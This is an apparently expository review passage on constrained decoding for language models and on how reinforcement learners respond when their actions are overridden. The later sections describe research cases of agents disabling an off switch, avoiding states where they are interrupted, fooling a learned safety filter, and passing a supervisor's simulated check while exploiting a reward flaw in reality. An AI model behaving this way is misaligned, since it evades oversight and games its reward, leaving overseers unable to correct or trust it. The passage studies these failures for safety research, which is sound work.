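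AprAD lets the model write AA and then removes that text's probability from the distribution. This lowers the chance of starting with A from $1/2$ to $1/3$. The method then goes through the failed text from the start, keeping each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore keeps the first A two times out of three and otherwise switches to B. The final probability of AB is

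$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

which is halfway between the mask's answer and the target's. AprAD has no guarantee of reaching the target, because it reconsiders its earlier choices only when the model actually makes an error.

For the texts that avoid a vowel, Melcer and colleagues compared AprAD with a version of ASAp that restarts the whole text after each error. They used 25 prompts and had AI researchers rate the results without knowing which method had produced them.

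| Method | Quality (1–5) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 |
| Token mask | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

ASAp scored badly because it usually reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after generating only a few words. A method with a better guarantee can therefore give worse results when model calls are limited.

AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, may undo earlier choices whenever the mask removes some of the probability, even if the model has not picked a forbidden token. In the PyTorch example, finding that `matrix_rank` is invalid lowers the corrected probability of the opening `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that opening with a probability of $0.55/60.46$, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another.

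The binary example shows how this works over several steps. Suppose the first digit is 0. Each further forced zero halves the estimate of $F(0)$, and the corrected probability of starting with 0 falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$, $1/5$, $1/9$ and finally $1/17$. At each stage AdapTrack may switch to 1, and the chance that it starts with 0 and never switches is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac35 \times \tfrac59 \times \tfrac{9}{17} = \tfrac{1}{17}$$

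Here a single run gives 00000 exactly the right probability, but the published proof covers only the relative odds of sequences the decoder has explored. The estimates for unexplored openings are still 1.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions that TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, gave longer names in its second version. The constraint allowed only the current names. With Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the mask produced the right name 18% of the time and AdapTrack 55%. This test was close to the worst case for a mask because the researchers chose functions whose familiar names were forbidden. On 1,000 real code files that used such functions, the rates were 36% and 49%. AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than the mask did when the old names were valid and about 60% more often when they were not. Going back a few tokens was enough to get most of the improvement.

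### Proposing and accepting new versions

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a desired distribution through repeated random changes. Theirs works as follows:

1. Generate a complete text with the mask.
2. Cut the text at a random point and generate a new ending, again with the mask.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one, and go back to step 2.

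If $w$ is the current text, $w'$ the new one, and $r(w' \mid w)$ the chance of proposing $w'$ from $w$, the probability of accepting $w'$ is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,r(w \mid w')}{p(w)\,r(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

The unknown total $p(C)$ appears in the target probabilities of both texts and cancels out, which makes the method practical. Every text is valid because the model generates it under the mask. The researchers also prove that the distance from the target never grows with further steps and eventually shrinks to zero, provided there is always some chance of restarting from the beginning.

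One version always starts the string again from the beginning. In the binary example, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step and 0.07 after five, compared with a target of 0.059.

On problems from Park and colleagues' benchmark, ten steps reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with the mask, depending on where the method cut the text. Because $p(C)$ is unknown, the researchers measured divergence from the model, which exceeds divergence from the target by a constant. These factors therefore don't apply directly to divergence from the target.

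They also used the texts as starting inputs for fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs. After an hour, fuzzing had reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from the mask's texts, 29.9% with ASAp's, and 33.7% with those from the best Markov-chain version. Among the Markov-chain versions, however, the ones closer to the target reached slightly fewer branches, so fidelity to the model was not the only factor. The Markov-chain versions also need up to ten further generations for each text, and the evidence comes from one model and two programs.

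### Estimating validity from the parser

All these methods do their extra work during generation. Özgü and colleagues move most of it to a training stage, run once for each grammar and model. Their method, SHIM, uses information that masking software already has. The parser tracks the text's position in the grammar, and a component called the lexer tracks progress within the current word or symbol.

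The researchers sample 1,000 texts from the model without a mask and label each one valid or invalid. They train a small statistical model to predict the label from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token, and use its prediction as an estimate of $F$. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. The mask still guarantees valid output, but the distribution may not converge to the target.

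Averaged over 14 grammars for a small programming task, the results were as follows:

| Method | KL divergence from the target | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

Logistic regression was even faster than the mask, probably because it avoided openings that force long endings. It came closer to the target than the mask did on three of four database queries, but on the fourth the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375.

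The comparison with ASAp is uneven because SHIM learned from ten times as many texts. The measure also covers only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model, so it leaves out many of the improbable texts whose probabilities a mask amplifies most.

A poor estimate of $F$ can also cause more distortion than no estimate. Nie and colleagues tested a low-compute estimate based on one token of lookahead. On four small JSON formats, it nearly eliminated the distortion in one and increased it in the other three. The distortion disappeared when they computed $F$ exactly, which is possible when the list of valid texts is short.

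### When the mask and the target agree

Language models are often nearly certain of the next token, and such low-entropy output might seem to leave a mask little to distort. This is true if the text the model is certain of is valid. The mask and the target both give every valid text at least its original probability $p(w)$, so the two distributions overlap by at least $p(C)$. As long as masked generation always finishes,

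$$\mathrm{TV}(q, p_C) \le 1 - p(C)$$

If a model would write valid text 99% of the time without help, the mask's distribution is within 0.01 of the target.

The two can also agree when the model's output is rarely valid. Nie and colleagues prove that they match at a given step exactly when $F$ is the same for every allowed token. The form field that must contain `true` or `false` is a simple example, because either token completes a valid answer.

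Low entropy makes the distortion worse when the likely text is invalid. In the two-letter example, Melcer and colleagues now suppose that the model almost always follows A with another A, choosing B once in 10,000 times. The target then gives AB a probability of about 0.0001, but the mask still gives it $1/2$. In a test with a toy model and small JSON formats, Nie and colleagues made sampling less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, and the average distance between mask and target rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Li and colleagues' largest gains also came with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

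In ordinary use, the mask may leave most outputs unchanged. Melcer and colleagues had a 15-billion-parameter model write Python programs under a constraint that barred nonexistent names. In about 80% of the tasks, every method gave the same outputs as the unconstrained model. Over the whole benchmark, 30.8% of programs passed their tests with the mask and 31.6% with AprAD. In the remaining tasks, the figures were 22.1% and 25.9%, so a benchmark average can hide most of the difference.

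Matching the target isn't always desirable either. Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for balanced strings of brackets, up to 16 characters long, and found a distance of more than 0.99 between the masked distribution and the target. Without the mask, the model had only about one chance in 70 million of writing a valid string, and nearly all of that probability was on the empty string, so a decoder that matched the target perfectly would almost always have returned the empty string.

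## Whether format constraints lower the quality of answers and code

A token mask changes how often a model writes each valid text, but most users want to know whether it makes the answers worse. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, partly because "format constraint" covers several problems with different causes. A format may require the model to give its answer before it has done any reasoning. A mask may force the model to spell ordinary text with tokens it rarely uses and then continue from an unfamiliar prefix. A constraint may also exclude the correct output.

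### The 2024 dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 8B, the same questions under several output formats. Three tasks needed reasoning: solving school maths problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects that people swap. On these, the models mostly did worst in "JSON mode", a provider setting meant to produce valid JSON. They did better in plain language, even when a second step converted the answer to JSON. When the task was to pick from a list, the models often did as well or better in JSON mode, which made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more accurate at choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

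Some of the damage on the letter task occurred because every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. Tam and colleagues also tried a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a *schema*, a description of the fields an output must have and what each may contain. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain language, and 86.1% on the letter task, compared with 83.1%. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of the plain-language scores.

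*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024), a rebuttal published by .txt, which sells constrained-decoding software, argues that the plain-language and JSON prompts differed too much for a fair comparison. On the letter task, LLaMA 3 8B's score had appeared to fall from about 70% to under 10%. One JSON prompt for that task included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields.

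Kurt also criticises the scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answer from each response. On one recorded batch of plain-language responses, this method gave a score of 57%, while a simple search for the wording the prompt had requested gave 35%. Many answers were written in forms such as "e-S-S-E", which a person can read but a simple program would reject.

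Kurt then reran the three tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with new prompts. Constrained output scored 78% against 77% for unconstrained output on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the letter task, and 44% against 41% on the object task. The letter task has 150 questions, so its gap is about six questions. Kurt's schema for that task also allowed only answers of four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as setting the format. The reruns are good evidence against a large loss on these tasks, but weak evidence of a gain.

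Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, repeated the tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and four constrained-decoding engines. Every engine matched or beat the unconstrained model. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. Kurt's schemas and those in *JSONSchemaBench* both put a reasoning field before the answer.

### Room to reason before the answer

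*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that a format with room only for a final answer limits what a language model can compute. A model passes through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, so if the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", it gets one pass, however long the question is. One pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network is almost certainly outside that class, so no model restricted this way could do it reliably for networks of every size. If the grammar lets the model write out intermediate steps first, then for any polynomial-time algorithm, some model can carry it out.

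The proof covers grammars with a finite list of possible answers. An instruction to reply in one word would impose the same limit if the model followed it, so the mask isn't the cause.

Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`, then applies the mask until the closing marker, `>>`. They tested it on maths problems whose answers are formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for five of the nine models they tested.

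| Model | Direct answer, no mask | Direct answer, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ 32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Masking a direct answer changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points across the nine models, so the mask did almost no harm by itself. Constrained output scored poorly only in comparison with output that included reasoning. CRANE beat unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because it produced fewer malformed formulas. With Qwen2.5-Math, the share of formulas that software could not parse fell from 18% to 6%.

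A grammar can also allow reasoning inside the constrained text. To translate English statements into formal logic, Banerjee and colleagues used a grammar that allowed comments, in which the models could reason. Llama 3.1 8B got 39.4% right with the mask on throughout, 32.0% without it, and 46.3% with CRANE. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar switch, turning the constraint on when the model produces a trigger token.

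### The instruction or the mask

A model that must answer in JSON usually gets both an instruction and a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated their effects by running the same prompts with and without the mask. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows six open-weight models' average accuracy in free text, and the change in percentage points when the prompt requested a format.

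| Model | Free text | Format requested, no mask | Format requested, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the format request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the average loss therefore came from the request, although the mask nearly doubled the loss for OLMo 3 7B.

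The formatting instruction seems to do harm by changing how much the model writes. Structured responses were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11.

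Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no quality on average, either when the prompt requested a format or when JSON was enforced. These are small or fast models. Lee and colleagues did not test the same companies' most capable models, which are probably affected even less.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that a mask cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer. They argue that a mask distorts the relative odds of valid texts but never lowers the probability of any of them, including the correct answer.

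Their experiments on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters are consistent with this. On the letter task, Qwen3.5 9B reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer. Applying a mask during extraction raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. The most consistent gains came from masks that used facts about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters, rather than from enforcing JSON.

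The proof can hold despite the 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured, because the two studies score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, while Lee and colleagues try to find the answer anyway, by searching the text or asking another model to judge it. A hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues shows why this matters. A model is about to write "89,000" where the format requires "89000". The mask blocks the comma, which forces the model away from its usual output, and it writes "890000" instead. This turns a right answer into a wrong one for a person reading the output, but software that accepts only bare digits could not have used "89,000" either.

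Lee and colleagues' XML grammar could cause the same trouble, because it barred the characters < and > from the reasoning text, even though solving a maths problem may well require them.

Some evidence still points towards harm. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers was 50% accurate when it wrote its reflections in free text and 38% accurate when a constraint forced them into a fixed structure. With the switch to the fixed structure, 23 right answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became right (p = 0.059). The test compared free text with a structured format, so it doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models below 3 billion parameters are most at risk, because keeping to a schema takes up a larger share of their capacity.

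### Token misalignment

A carelessly built mask can also do harm. Tokens often span several grammar symbols, and the naive decoder described earlier rejects some valid tokens because of this *token misalignment*.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show what happens when a model has to describe a person in JSON. Left alone, it writes an opening brace, a line break, and then a single token that combines a space with a quotation mark. Under a naive decoder, it chooses a tab instead, and goes on to put tabs where it would normally put spaces or nothing:

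`{"name"<tab>:<tab>"John Doe"<tab>,<tab>"age"<tab>:<tab>35`

The result is still valid JSON, but the imaginary person is now 35, whereas the unconstrained model made him 32. That hardly matters for an invented person, but a similar change in a maths problem can alter the answer.

DOMINO, a decoder by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, avoids the problem by precomputing which sequences of grammar symbols each token could span. During generation, a parser checks those sequences against the text so far and allows every token that fits. A lookahead setting controls how many symbols beyond the current one a token may cover. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with answers in JSON.

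| Decoder | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% | 15.5% |
| DOMINO, no lookahead | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| DOMINO, one symbol of lookahead | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| DOMINO, unlimited lookahead | 41.8% | 15.7% |

Mistral did worse with partial lookahead than with none. Without certain combined tokens, such as a closing brace followed by a comma, Llama could not write a list of more than one object. Unlimited lookahead recovered all the lost accuracy for both models. DOMINO also ran faster than unconstrained generation on this task because it could often predict the next few tokens from the grammar.

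Templates can also lower accuracy. Some tools save time by inserting fixed text, such as field names, without running the model, and they may split that text into tokens the model would not have generated. With one such tool, Mistral's accuracy fell to 34.5%. Allowing flexible spacing brought it back to 40.3% but slowed generation.

### Rules that exclude correct programs

Code is harder to constrain than JSON because the rules are more complicated. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, analyse the problem with three sets of programs:

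- The *model language* contains the programs the model is reasonably likely to write.
- The *target language* contains the programs that the programming language's specification accepts.
- The *constrained language* contains the programs the decoder permits.

They define alignment as the overlap of all three sets divided by their union. A decoder is *sound* if it permits only valid programs and *complete* if it permits all of them. Achieving both is unrealistic for a language with a complex type system. An incomplete decoder does the most damage when the model tends to write the valid programs it excludes, because the model then has to continue in a less likely way.

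One experiment tested six models on 159 problems in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, with and without an existing decoder that enforces the type rules. At the lowest temperature, all six solved fewer problems with the decoder. The loss ranged from 2.8 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B to 10 for Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the highest score without the decoder and fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. The loss did not follow model size in any simple way.

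In a task to count even and odd palindromes, Gemma 2 2B without constraints called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it later in the file, which TypeScript allows but the decoder does not support. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that aren't numbers. It then wrote a helper function that nothing called. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. The decoder's type checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model had written without constraints.

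In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models to write programs that the decoder accepts. Qwen's score under the constraint rose to 77.6%, but the fine-tuned model scored 82.0% without the constraint.

TOML, a format for configuration files, has a grammar simple enough for a complete decoder. Biagiola and colleagues tested one on 100 documents and then removed small features from its grammar. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the reference exactly.

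| Decoder | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen3 Coder Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |

The complete grammar helped more when a model made more mistakes on its own. Without it, 41% of the smallest model's documents were invalid, compared with 10% of the 32B model's. The 80B model made almost no syntax errors.

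An incomplete grammar, however, could ruin the best model's output. People usually write `port = 80`. When the grammar banned the space before the equals sign, the 80B model hit its time or token limit in 97% of runs, even though every document could still be expressed by writing `port= 80` instead. Banning comments had no effect, presumably because the models had little reason to write any.

Incomplete rules also occur outside such experiments. Geng and colleagues ran four engines on the official tests for JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON formats. The tests cover 45 categories of features. Every engine wrongly rejected valid output in some categories, from five for XGrammar to 18 for llama.cpp. XGrammar was the most permissive and also let through invalid output in 38 categories.

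### Schemas with no place for "unknown"

A schema can exclude the correct answer even when the engine enforces it perfectly. Suppose a hospital uses a model to extract data from patients' notes, and the schema requires one of the eight common blood types. One patient's notes don't include a blood type. The model assigns probability 0.95 to "not stated", 0.02 to O+, 0.015 to A+, and 0.015 to the other six types together. The mask removes "not stated" and rescales the rest, so O+ now has probability 0.4 and A+ has 0.3. A decoder that always picks the most likely token will output O+. The finished record doesn't show whether the model found that value in the notes.

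Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because the rule forbids the right answer. The same problem arises when a model would otherwise refuse a request or ask for clarification, but the schema accepts only a number or a choice from a list.

Most questions in the benchmarks in this dispute have a definite answer, so the scores don't measure how often a model invents a value when it has none. The scores can also reward guessing. SmolLM3 3B scored 22.9% in free text on four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from chance. Masking raised its score by 5 points or more in two of the four formats, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the narrower choice of answers rather than to better reasoning. Tam and colleagues' diagnosis task also rewards a forced choice, because the correct disease is always on the list.

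Two results come closer to measuring invented content. In Zhang and colleagues' difficult database test, described earlier, every query named a column that did not exist. In Lee and colleagues' maths test, when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano often filled the required answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The model's accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for the older GPT-5 nano with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON. In both tests the output satisfied the grammar, but the grammar could not require the content to be real.

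The obvious remedy is to let the field hold "unknown" or a null value, and to tell the model so in the prompt. The schema then allows the correct answer, so the mask can no longer make it less likely. But this doesn't help if the model would have guessed anyway. A model that gives O+ a probability of 0.95 without any evidence will usually write O+ under either schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) therefore scores the structure and content of each output separately.

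## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are changed

Most of the side effects described so far can occur with a policy that has finished learning. If training continues under an override, the learner receives data about actions it did not choose. Some algorithms then learn the policy that would be best without the override, while others learn one that avoids being overridden, for instance by staying out of the states where the override acts or by switching it off.

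### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied robots whose operator can press a stop button. If being stopped reduces a robot's reward, training may favour policies that disable the button. It can also teach the robot to avoid tasks during which it is often stopped. In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor job more important.

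Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, let $\theta$ be the probability that the interruption takes effect, and let $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ be the policy the robot then follows. The executed policy is

$$\pi_{\text{executed}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

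A learner is *safely interruptible* if, under some schedule that raises $\theta$ towards 1, its base policy $\pi$ still converges to the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

A two-state example from the same paper shows how this goal differs from earning the most reward under interruptions. Rewards lose half their value with each step of delay. In the first state, the learner can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. The second state pays 1 per step, except when an interruption forces an action that pays nothing. Staying is worth 1.8 in total, and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the policy that earns the most under interruptions never enters the state where they happen.

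### The policy as learned and the policy as executed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to overrides in general. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds to the usual description of a task a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual* policy and the resulting behaviour the *empirical* policy. Shields, token masks and faulty motors all fit this description. Because $P_A$ takes the whole policy as input, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

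In an ordinary task, the standard definitions of what a learner should converge to all give the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions can give different policies when the executed action can differ from the proposed one.

The most direct definition is *reward maximisation*, which selects the policy with the highest return while the override is running. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards the ones that score well, without evaluating individual actions. The resulting policy is adapted to the override. If the override is a perfect filter, the theorem by Oh and colleagues means that the policy need not lose any long-run reward.

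*Bellman optimality* works through estimates of how good each action is. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after executing $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. Since $P_A$ appears nowhere in this equation, the solution is the optimal policy for the task with no override.

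The third definition replaces the maximum with the value of the next action, which under an override could mean either the action the policy proposes or the one the system executes. If it means the proposed action, the solution is again the one for the task without an override. If it means the executed action, Langlois and Everitt call the definition the *empirical policy value*, and its estimates include the effect of overrides at later steps. But the policy still picks the current action with the highest estimate, as if the system were certain to execute it.

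A policy can escape an override by steering towards states where the override is less restrictive, or by changing its choices so that they don't trigger it. Reward maximisation can favour both strategies, the empirical policy value can favour only the first, and the other definitions favour neither. Langlois and Everitt cite an example of the second from earlier work by Saunders and colleagues, in which a learner found actions that fooled a learned filter.

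Another problem with the empirical policy value is that a solution may not exist. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the override acts only when the policy picks a particular action with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action has the highest estimated value, so the policy should always pick it. But once the policy always picks it, the override makes the action a bad choice.

### Where the update rules part

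Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and correct one entry after each step. Sarsa takes its name from the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In Langlois and Everitt's versions, both correct the entry for the action $a$ that the system executed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(T - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the correction and $T$ is the target, which differs between the algorithms. Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the table's values for the next state are 10 for "cross" and 2 for "stop". The policy proposes crossing, and the override makes the robot stop.

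| Algorithm | Target $T$ | Next action $b$ | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ | The one with the highest estimate | 10 |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',b)$ | A draw from the learner's policy | 10 |
| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',b)$ | The one the system executes | 2.8 |

Empirical Sarsa therefore learns a low value for this next state, while the other two continue to value it as if the robot could cross. Virtual Sarsa uses the same rule as the modified Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong designed to be safely interruptible. They proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Langlois and Everitt proved that, for overrides in general, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the task without an override, and Empirical Sarsa converges to the empirical policy value if one exists.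 All three proofs assume that training executes every action in every state infinitely often.

### A supervisor that simulates the policy first

Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms and an evolution strategy on a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting gives a reward of -3. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and forces an abort if the simulated policy exploits the flaw.

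Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of a switch.

| Learner | First choice | Action in simulation | Action proposed in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
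| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning assigned a value of 2.8 to choosing reality because its table left out the supervisor, and the supervisor then aborted nearly every run. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the aborts when choosing where to work, so it stayed in simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy needed far more training data. Its final policy behaved well in the simulated check, so the supervisor never stopped it from exploiting the flaw in reality.

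The three table-based learners started with the intended behaviour only because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates. Training then lowered their rewards.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are nevertheless the preferable learners here, because their repeated aborts make it obvious that the reward function rewards the wrong thing, and a developer can then fix it. The evolution strategy gets the most reward but gives the supervisor no sign of the flaw. This argument assumes that somebody looks at the aborted runs and that the supervisor stays active until the developer has fixed the reward. Without the supervisor, the Q-learning policy would immediately exploit the real task.

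### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier set of test tasks, includes one with an off switch. A robot on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. Stepping on a button disables the interruption but makes the route longer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the task and gives the lengths of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps.

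The direct route returns 42 if nothing stops the robot and −100 if something does, for an average of −29. The route over the button always returns 38. A reward-maximising learner should therefore press the button, but the designers wanted a learner that takes the direct route and accepts the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners on this task. A2C, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result depended on updating it with the action the robot had executed, which required the researchers to change their code.

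Another of their tasks places a flask of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a reward of 5, but afterwards 90% of the robot's actions are random. A good learner should take these changes to its actions into account and avoid the flask. Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both tasks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

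Leike and colleagues had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but reaches the same result as Q-learning. The differences depend instead on which next action the algorithm uses to compute its update target.

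No algorithm got both tasks right, because each one either takes changes to its actions into account or ignores them. A designer can get around this by recording the two kinds of change differently. If the log for the whisky task contains the actions the policy proposed, the random stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. This works only if the change depends only on what the policy does in the current state, so it would fail for a supervisor who also simulates the policy in other states.

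### Recording the proposed or the executed action

A small example shows how much the choice of record matters. A delivery cart can take a ramp or a lift, and the episode then ends. The lift pays 2. On the ramp the cart tips over, which costs 10. When the policy proposes the ramp, an override sends the cart to the lift, either nine times out of ten or always. With enough data, the learner's estimates are:

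| Ramp proposals blocked | Action in the record | Estimate for ramp | Estimate for lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | Executed | −10 | 2 |
| 9 in 10 | Proposed | 0.8 | 2 |
| All | Executed | Its initial value | 2 |
| All | Proposed | 2 | 2 |

If the executed action is recorded, the learner estimates what happens when a cart takes the ramp. If the proposed action is recorded, it estimates what happens when the policy proposes the ramp, which is nothing bad as long as the override never fails. Proposing the ramp then gets the same estimate as proposing the action that replaces it, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing the ramp. This is the simplest case of action aliasing.

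A penalty for blocked proposals breaks the tie. If each blocked proposal reduces the reward by 1, the estimate for the ramp in the last row falls to 1, and the learner chooses the lift. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with and without such penalties on a grid with a moving obstacle. The only version that found the best route had no penalty and used a policy that ranked three actions for the shield to choose from. The versions with penalties settled on worse routes.

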